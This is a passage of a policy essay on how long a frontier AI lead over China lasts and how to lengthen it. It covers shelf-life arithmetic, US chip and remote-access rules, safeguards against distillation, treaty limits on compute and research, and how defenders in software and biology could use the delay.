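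This evidence has limits. The post gives GLM a zero share in weeks when its own daily figures show people using GLM-5.1, so its tallies contain errors. OpenRouter's users are also unusually willing to switch models, and Chinese models were the most popular there before the order. Reuters' *A new inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up* quotes the analyst Poe Zhao, who expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning that developers would send some tasks to GLM-5.2 and keep the rest on the models they already used.

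In July, after Fable 5 came back, the share of American businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points to 43.5%, according to Ramp's data. The share paying for platforms that serve open-weight and Chinese models was 6.1%, up from 4.5% in January, but some of that growth may have come before the order. The data don't cover the foreign customers the order was meant to exclude.

There is good evidence that Chinese open-weight models are gaining users, but little evidence that the June order caused this. Price is a simpler explanation. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, while Fable 5 cost $50. The order could still have a slower effect, because governments and large companies take years to change suppliers, and some may now want a model that nobody can switch off. Not all of them will choose a Chinese one. According to Gordon, Japan suggested that it might turn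 to OpenAI for help with cyber defence, which would replace one American supplier with another.

### Reasons to protect a lead of months

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the strongest claim for the value of a short lead in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Qian quotes. He argues that democracies can slow AI development for safety only by as much as they lead China, because if they slow down more, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible.

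The arithmetic is simple if the rival keeps going at its usual pace. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and then works at a fraction r of the speed that would preserve its lead. It loses 1 − r months of lead every month, so the lead lasts for

L / (1 − r) months

A leader with a seven-month lead could stop completely for seven months, work at half speed for 14 months, or work at 80% of normal speed for almost three years before its rival catches up. The lead could last longer if the rival learns from the leader's models, since the rival would then slow down too.

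Weight security matters even if it doesn't extend the lead. If a rival copies the newest model on the day it is finished, the gap closes and the leader can no longer slow down without falling behind. A few months of protection can therefore be valuable, provided the leader uses them for testing and safety work. If the leader continues at full speed, those months bring only sales for the company and a military advantage for its government. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the argument, because a larger lead would make his company's models worth more.

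It is hard to know how large the lead is while relying on it. Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled Fable and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out. General benchmarks don't measure hacking ability, so his estimate may still have been right. But a government that had planned a six-month pause based on it would have had reason to worry.

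In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang give a different reason for guarding weights, which is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They compare such AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and want states to secure both advanced chips and the weights of the most capable models. For restraint between great powers they rely mainly on deterrence, including the threat that states would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance.

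The relevant delay is the time a small group needs to obtain the capability. This could be years, which defenders can use to repair software or prepare for an engineered disease. China would benefit from that delay as much as the United States would, so the argument doesn't depend on the United States staying ahead. But a single open-weight release of an equivalent model, by any developer in any country, would give the small group the capability, so the plan works only if every state able to train such a model agrees to hold it back.

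### Reasons to doubt that the lead is worth its price

On 24 July 2026, a large group of companies published Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, but not Anthropic. They accept that nobody can recall published weights, but argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that early restrictions on open models would drive innovation overseas.

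Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or applications, and cheap models increase demand for all of these. Their argument about defenders is still serious, at least for software, where a company can scan its own code before an attacker does. It is weaker for biology, where Pilz and colleagues doubt that better models would help defenders much. The letter also defends the freedom to publish weights, but it gives no argument against strong security at companies that keep their weights private.

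Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* predicts that if Washington restricted American open-weight releases, China would keep publishing its own, and universities, start-ups and governments that can't afford closed models would build on Chinese ones. Chinese models account for 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The essay acknowledges that downloads don't measure revenue or actual use, and that export controls may gain time. Its prediction is plausible because most of these users have no other affordable option, but it applies to a ban on publishing, not to a duty to secure closed weights.

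Controls can also redirect investment. Stout cites research by Ernest Liu and colleagues on the China Rule, a set of American export restrictions from 2007. Chinese imports of the targeted goods fell in the short term, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. Unlike most of the forecasts about Fable, this is real evidence, though it concerns physical goods. A Chinese laboratory already has strong reasons to train the best model it can, so a control on American weights may add little to its efforts. Controls on chips probably do more to increase Chinese investment in the controlled technology.

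Stout also objects that a ban on open models would give a small group of American firms a legally protected market. A security duty could unintentionally have a similar effect, because the cost of a guarded site would bankrupt a small company but not a large one. The effect would be modest if the duty applied only to the few frontier models, whose developers are all rich.

Qian questions the purpose of the lead. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. The policies she examined implied that a larger lead is always better. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI, because evidence that China is behind does not reassure people. They point instead to China's electricity supply, engineers or the popularity of its open models, most of which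 she thinks matter little at the frontier.

How large a lead needs to be depends on what it is for. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers give the government a new model for up to 30 days before release. A seven-month lead easily covers that review, and the delays need not add up from one model to the next if the developer keeps working during each review. Installing stronger security might take a year or more, which is longer than the present lead over China but much shorter than the time a small group would need to catch up. Nobody knows how long it would take to solve the problem of controlling AI systems far more capable than people, so no lead observed so far can safely be assumed to be enough for that.

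### Holders and non-holders under a treaty

A treaty might forbid the states and companies that hold the most capable weights from transferring them. The obvious comparison is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It recognised the five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states and required the other members to forgo nuclear weapons. In return, it promised those other members help with peaceful nuclear technology, and all members agreed to negotiate towards disarmament. Many non-nuclear states complain that the five have not kept their commitments.

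A treaty that bans transferring weights but leaves every state free to train need not divide states permanently. Suppose a guarded model took 10^26 FLOP to train and a middling state can afford a hundredth of that. If the compute requirement falls tenfold a year and the state's compute budget doubles each year, it can train its own equivalent after about 18 months without anyone having broken the treaty.

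However, the state would not catch up with the leaders. If their training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the state will need about 22 months to match the model they finish a year later. Under the treaty, it would eventually get each capability, but the same few holders would keep the newest ones. A treaty could keep a given capability from non-holders permanently only if it also stopped them from training, either directly or by denying them chips.

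The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to Mondaq, and many supposedly independent national models are built on American or Chinese ones. The United Arab Emirates built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore switched the base of its SEA-LION model to Qwen. For states like these, published weights are the quickest way to get a strong model, and often the only way. They would lose far more from a treaty that counted publishing weights as a transfer than from one that covered only closed weights.

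Publication would also be the hardest part of a treaty for China to agree to. Its draft export controls would grant licences for open releases almost automatically, and its developers gain worldwide influence from these releases. If a treaty banned them, Beijing would probably want something valuable in exchange, such as access to better chips. If a treaty allowed them, any Chinese release that matched a guarded American model would make the duty to guard that model's weights pointless.

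The reaction to the June order gives some idea of what other states would ask for. They wanted access. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models, while Macron explored with other G7 leaders and the companies how trusted partners might deploy them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). In negotiations over a treaty, non-holders could reasonably turn this into more exact demands:

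- **A promise not to cut off service without notice.** A fixed notice period would give hospitals, banks and ministries time to move to another model.
- **Early help with defence.** Institutions in about 15 countries eventually got access to a Mythos model through Project Glasswing, but at Anthropic's discretion. A treaty could make such help an obligation.
- **An end date for each control.** With a floating threshold, non-holders wouldn't go on waiting for something their rivals could download.
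- **Copies on their own soil.** A holder might install the weights in a sealed, jointly guarded facility abroad. This would protect the host against a sudden shutdown, but every extra site is another place from which to steal the weights.

Holders would resist the first demand most. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models, and a government that values those tools will want an exception for national security. The June order was issued on national security grounds, so a promise containing that exception would not have prevented it.

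Holders might be able to keep a narrower promise. They could guarantee uninterrupted access to any model that a rival has already matched, and reserve the right to suspend newer ones. This would do little harm to their security, because suspending a matched model would not deny the capability to anyone who has another supplier. Non-holders would be several months behind the frontier, but they could build public services on a model without fearing that the US or Chinese government would cut off their access.

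## Lengthening the delay and preparing for its end

A government can't change how much compute a guarded model took to train, but it can lengthen the time a rival needs to match it. Limits on chips and rented computing reduce the compute available to a rival, while measures against distillation and limits on research slow catch-up progress. The measures in force at the end of 2026 will probably delay a large Chinese laboratory by a few months. The value of that delay depends on what defenders can finish in that time. Companies can fix a lot of software in half a year, but most preparations against an engineered disease take longer.

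### Which measure changes which term

In the shelf-life formula, T = ln(C/B) / ln(g × h), a chip limit lowers B, the largest training run a rival can carry out, and may also lower h, the factor by which B grows each year. Less distillation or slower research lowers g, the yearly factor of catch-up progress. The table assumes that training the guarded model took 10^26 FLOP, and that a large laboratory can use 2 × 10^25 FLOP and a small group 10^23. Before any of the measures, g is 10 and h is 2 for both rivals.

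| Measure | Term | Large laboratory waits | Small group waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6 months | 28 months |
| Cut the rival's largest run to a third | B | 11 months | 32 months |
| Stop the rival's budget growing | h | 8 months | 36 months |
| Halve catch-up progress to fivefold | g | 8 months | 36 months |
| All three | B, h and g | 20 months | 60 months |

Cutting the budget to a third adds a little over four months to a rival's wait, however far behind the rival is. Slower catch-up progress lengthens the wait proportionally, so it adds two months for the large laboratory and eight for the small group. The measures also reinforce each other. Their separate effects on the large laboratory's wait add up to about eight months, but together they lengthen it by almost 14.

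A chip limit is therefore the stronger tool against a large laboratory, if it cuts the budget that far. For small groups, the speed at which better methods spread matters more.

### The rule on overseas data centres

American rules already required a licence to ship the best AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. BIS (2026) describes its rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, as a way to keep companies from avoiding the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

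A supplier of advanced chips now needs a licence if it knows a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, or roughly 750 Nvidia H100s, according to Reuters in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

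The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a foreign data centre starts selling more than the permitted amount to Chinese customers, its operator needs a licence, as National Law Review explains. Exporters must find out who a data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also requires a licence when remote access is used to train models for Chinese companies, which would cover a Chinese laboratory that has a foreign company train its model.

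In the same document, BIS formally deleted ECCN 4E091, its unenforced control on model weights. The United States therefore has a rule on the rented chips a Chinese laboratory could use to train an equivalent model, but no longer has one on the original weights.

The threshold restricts large jobs more than small ones. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might use 40% of that. At this rate, 750 H100s would complete about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in three months, a little over half of what DeepSeek-V3.2 took. A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest Chinese runs, would take about two years. So the threshold rules out training a flagship model at one rented site, but it allows experiments, post-training and smaller models. It offers no protection against a small group, which could complete 10^23 FLOP on 750 chips in four days.

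### Reported delays in China

Outsiders know about the rule's effects mostly from people who spoke to Reuters anonymously. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. One source said that better safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay, and that the new rule could push the release from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model.

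Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. It has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. According to The Business Times, the company expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, and a source estimated that Kimi K4 might not appear until around mid-2027. The Information reported that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The company has also been looking for computing power in Europe.

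These reports are better evidence of what the companies expect than of what the rule has done. GLM-5.5 was already late when the rule was a week old, and operators with existing Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). BIS will decide each application separately, so Moonshot may not lose all its overseas computing. If it has to release half as often, its latest model will be three months older on average, even if each new model is as close to the frontier on release as before.

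The rule may also face a legal challenge, because it departs from the Commerce Department's earlier advice on cloud services and because BIS itself had supported the bill to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that BIS appears to be claiming an expansion of its existing powers. A long dispute would matter because flagship models take months to train, and a laboratory that expects the rule to be struck down may wait.

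### Can Huawei replace the rented chips?

Chinese chips could make up part of the loss. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend processors. But he said the Chinese chip industry still struggles to provide enough computing capacity for training, and he called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether domestic systems can sustain long runs at close to Western performance. Reliability matters as much as speed because a flagship run occupies thousands of chips for months, and every failure wastes some of that time. Reuters' source said capacity inside China couldn't make up for what Moonshot would lose abroad.

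Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin Feng of VOA that he expects the gap with leading American models to widen in the near term. Over time, however, the move to domestic chips could make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. In the formula, the rule lowers B now but may raise h later. Suppose it cuts a laboratory's budget to a third, and the resulting investment in Chinese chips makes the budget triple each year instead of doubling. After about 2.7 years, the budget would match what it would have been without the rule, and it would be larger from then on. Nobody knows whether the rule will have that effect, but anyone who counts on a long delay from chip limits should allow for it.

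### Measures against distillation

Developers of closed models can slow their rivals without a new law. They look for groups of accounts that behave like a data-collection operation, block them, and hide the reasoning their models go through before answering. Hiding the reasoning helps because a model trained on another model's outputs learns far more from worked solutions than from bare answers. According to VOA, OpenAI says it disrupted an attempt to extract this reasoning and linked some of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

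In September 2026 Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Earlier that year it had alleged 16 million, though better detection may explain some of the increase. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture.

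Safeguards have slowed development at Zhipu and Moonshot, according to sources in a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. But one source said Moonshot responded by distilling from Google and Meta models instead. Rivals can pick the least protected of the strong models, so Anthropic and OpenAI can't solve the problem by themselves. Even if all four American companies had good safeguards, a rival could still distill from the best open-weight model. Safeguards can therefore protect, at most, the best guarded model's lead over the best model still available as a teacher.

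Safeguards are therefore more likely to produce a lead of about nine months than the 13 months the Institute for Progress calculated for a world without distillation.

Chan expects safeguards to cause delays sooner than the data-centre rule. Distilled data mainly helps with post-training, which developers use to produce releases between flagship models. Restrictions on rented computing will mostly affect the large pre-training runs for the flagships. If he is right, the delays in late 2026 should come mainly from safeguards, and those later in 2027 mainly from the rule.

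### Would less compute also slow research?

Researchers need compute to test new training methods, so a chip limit might slow a rival's catch-up progress as well as shrink its budget. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked for evidence of this in 36 innovations used to pre-train two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he estimated how many operations the experiments in the paper that introduced it took and how fast the researchers' hardware was.

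| Innovation | What it does | Operations | Hardware, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Provides the basic design of modern language models | 4 × 10^19 | Less than 0.1 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Spreads the memory needed for training across many chips | Negligible | About 50 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Computes a central step of the Transformer faster | 6 × 10^20 | About 2.5 |

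Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under various limits. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of them. So would a cap of eight H100s, which is far stricter than any export control. Nine took a negligible number of operations, in many cases because they are faster ways to do the same calculation, which researchers can check without training a whole model.

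These counts have errors in both directions. Barnett included only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts and much of the later work showing that the methods also work at scale. This makes caps look weaker than they would be. But researchers with little compute would also use it more carefully, running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones earlier, which makes caps look stronger. The study also leaves out post-training and anything that closed laboratories keep secret. Half of the innovations do not necessarily account for half of the progress, since the Transformer has probably saved more compute than all the others together, and its inventors could have developed it under either cap.

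Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because they already have enough hardware for algorithmic research. This could change, because the hardware used to develop a typical innovation has roughly doubled each year, and the number of operations has grown about 2.5-fold. If that growth continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, somewhat more than the data-centre rule lets a Chinese company rent at one site without a licence.

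Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach a much less relaxed conclusion with a model from the economics of innovation. Let A be the quality of algorithms and E the compute that developers spend on experiments. Their model assumes that A grows at the rate

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where β sets how much harder new ideas become to find and λ sets how much extra compute helps. In the long run this gives

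growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If experimental compute grows half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast. Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, to calculate that AI agents able to succeed half the time at month-long software tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

Their result depends on the assumption that compute is the only limit on research. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the equation. If researchers and compute matter equally and both have been growing at the same rate, halving the growth of compute alone slows algorithmic progress by only a quarter. They and Barnett disagree largely on this point, since his catalogue suggests that good ideas have often needed little compute. His evidence is more direct, but it comes from a time when researchers could easily run follow-up experiments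 on a promising idea.

The disagreement matters less for controls aimed at a single country. Chinese laboratories use methods from all over the world, and American companies and universities will keep publishing new ones whatever happens to China's chip supply. A limit on Chinese compute lowers B, but only a limit that applies to nearly everyone could have much effect on g.

### A treaty that also limits research

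*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, drafts such a limit. They offer it as an example of what governments might sign to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and expect that governments would negotiate the details and probably spread them over several agreements.

In the regime that *The Closing Window* summarises, states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute. To enforce the ban, they would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and install mechanisms that can detect forbidden training. They would also restrict research that raises general AI capabilities or makes it easier to train a model across many small sites. Each state would apply the rules at home and let others verify that it does. People could keep using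 existing models.

The ban would cap B, the budget available to any rival, but the cap alone would only delay a dangerous model. Suppose such a model would take 10^26 FLOP to train today and the treaty bans runs above 10^24. If catch-up progress cuts the compute needed tenfold a year, someone could train the model legally after two years. At 60-fold it would take just over 13 months, and at 1.5-fold more than 11 years. If the model needed only three times the permitted compute, tenfold progress would bring it under the limit in less than six months.

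States could keep lowering the ceiling, but Barnett points out that the smallest clusters would escape monitoring. If methods kept improving, a dangerous model might eventually require only one consumer graphics chip, and inspectors could not find every such chip. He therefore argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. The arithmetic supports his conclusion unless the ceiling is far below what a dangerous model requires or catch-up progress is near the bottom of the estimated range.

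The proposal is meant to prevent dangerous weights from being created. Once a state has trained such a model, it can't prove that it has deleted every copy, and inspectors would have to watch every small cluster that could run it. Requiring the state to guard the weights would then be a poor substitute for not having trained the model.

### Objections to limiting research

Research is much harder to inspect than a data centre. Barnett suggests keeping track of leading researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, but some might move to countries that refuse to join the treaty. A state might also run a secret programme, and a state without one would have trouble proving it, because few governments would let foreigners search their classified laboratories. But the number of people who can advance the frontier is still fairly small, so others might notice if a government recruited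 many of them. A state also has to believe that cheating would have consequences, which in the extreme case could mean military force.

Another objection to restricting efficiency research is that it would limit scientific freedom, and this objection is partly practical. FlashAttention makes language models cheaper to train, but also models that help doctors or chemists. A law against efficiency research would cover a large part of computer science, including ideas that a student could work out on paper. US law offers a precedent, since it has treated nuclear-weapon designs as secret from the moment someone conceives them since 1946. But few people outside weapons programmes need those designs, whereas millions use AI software. Barnett wants to restrict only research on general capabilities, and he accepts that this would delay benefits as well as risks. Nobody has yet written a definition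 that would reliably separate that research from other research.

Automated research could make the whole approach obsolete. Interviews with scientists achieve little if an AI system can search for better training methods by itself, perhaps on only a few chips. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility from their model by assuming that compute, not labour, limits progress. If they are wrong, g could rise even while a treaty holds everyone's compute constant. Limits on research would therefore have to begin before such AI systems exist, when governments have the least evidence that the limits are needed.

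### What defenders could do with the time

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability first appearing at a leading developer and spreading to many others. Because governments can seldom prevent that spread permanently, she thinks they should use this time to make society harder to harm.

Pilz and colleagues call the same interval the critical period. They recommend that developers use it to test new models for dangerous abilities and report the results to the government. Officials can then decide whether to slow the spread of any they find, prepare for it, or do both. They may have to pay for defensive tools if companies see no profit in building them. They may also have to change the law. An AI system that defends a power grid, for instance, might need access to sensitive networks and permission to act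 without a human approving each step first.

The useful part of the delay is shorter than the shelf life, because defenders can't start until they know about the ability and have access to it:

usable time = T − d

Here d is the time from the model's completion until defenders can work with it. If a rival needs seven months and the developer spends two of them on internal testing, defenders have five. A developer can therefore lengthen the buffer by giving defenders access sooner, without slowing any rival.

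For a small group, T is the time the group would need to train its own model or the time until somebody publishes an equivalent, whichever is shorter. A group that would need 28 months to train its own model may have to wait only seven if a large laboratory releases the weights of an equivalent one.

### Early access for software defenders

Software suits this strategy because its flaws already exist. Defenders with a better model can find them before attackers do, and once a flaw is repaired, attackers can't exploit it, however capable their model is.

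Anthropic tried this in April 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected institutions through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it publicly. If open-weight Chinese models trail by about seven months, these institutions could expect attackers to have a comparable model from around November. They may have had longer, since DeepSeek's model trailed by more in CAISI's hacking tests than in most of its other tests. They had less time to fix simpler flaws. Anthropic said Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the ones in Amazon's report from June.

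The number of flaws that partners find with such a model is a poor measure of success. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has confirmed it, written a fix, checked that the fix breaks nothing else and persuaded users to install it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, normally gives software makers 90 days to release a fix, and users another 30 to install it, before publishing the details.

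Suppose defenders find 600 serious flaws in the first month, maintainers then fix 100 a month, and users take a month to install each fix. If the attackers' model arrives after seven months, users will have closed 500 of the flaws and 100 will still be open. Finding flaws faster wouldn't help, but a second team of maintainers would let users close all 600 by the end of the fifth month. Early access to a model is therefore worth most to those who can also repair software quickly, and a programme that leaves out the volunteers who maintain widely used free software would miss many of them.

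Some users install fixes very late. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, yet two months later the attack spread through computers around the world that still lacked the update, including some in British hospitals. Releasing a fix can even help attackers, who compare the old and new versions to see what changed. Some industrial equipment can't take updates at all, and replacing it may take years.

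Still, a delay of a few months is useful to software defenders even if they can't fix every flaw in that time, because each fix helps by itself and they can start with the most dangerous flaws.

### Biology takes longer

Defenders can't search for an engineered virus before someone makes it, so they have to prepare for a whole class of threats and then respond to the one that appears. The response to Covid-19 was the fastest of its kind, but almost 11 months still passed between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 and the first approval of a thoroughly tested vaccine, in Britain. By then the disease had killed well over a million people. Manufacturing and distributing enough doses for most of the world took much longer.

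A better AI model might speed up vaccine design, but clinical trials and factories already took up most of the time.

Controls on physical inputs look more promising. Pilz and colleagues recommend checking orders for synthetic DNA against known dangerous sequences and controlling certain laboratory equipment. These measures could stop an attacker even if instructions for making a pathogen were freely available, and they don't require defenders to have a better model than the attacker. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check orders, so governments would have to make screening compulsory in many countries, which is unlikely within seven months.

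### When a delay is long enough

A delay is meaningful when the usable time is longer than a specific defensive task takes. The table compares two cases, and in both, defenders get access after two months. In the first, a rival or an open-weight release ends the delay after seven months. In the second, a small group has to train its own model, which takes 28 months. The times for screening and replacing equipment are rough guesses.

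| Defensive task | Time needed | 5 usable months | 26 usable months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government review of a new model | 1 month | Enough | Enough |
| Fixing known flaws in well-maintained software | About 4 months | Usually enough | Enough |
| Making DNA screening compulsory in the main supplier countries | 1 to 2 years | Too short | Probably enough |
| Replacing equipment that can't take updates | Several years | Too short | Too short |

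The same test applies to measures that lengthen the delay. A chip limit that adds four months gives software defenders time to repair many more flaws, but nine usable months are still too few to introduce DNA screening. Adding 14 months could be enough, but that would require all three changes, to B, h and g, and the delay would end early if anyone published an equivalent model.

Defenders can also manage with a shorter delay if they start work before the dangerous model exists. Pilz and colleagues advise governments to set up precautionary mechanisms early, because nobody can reliably predict which abilities will favour attackers. If a screening law takes 18 months and a legislature starts on it a year before the first dangerous model is finished, only six months of work remain when the delay begins.
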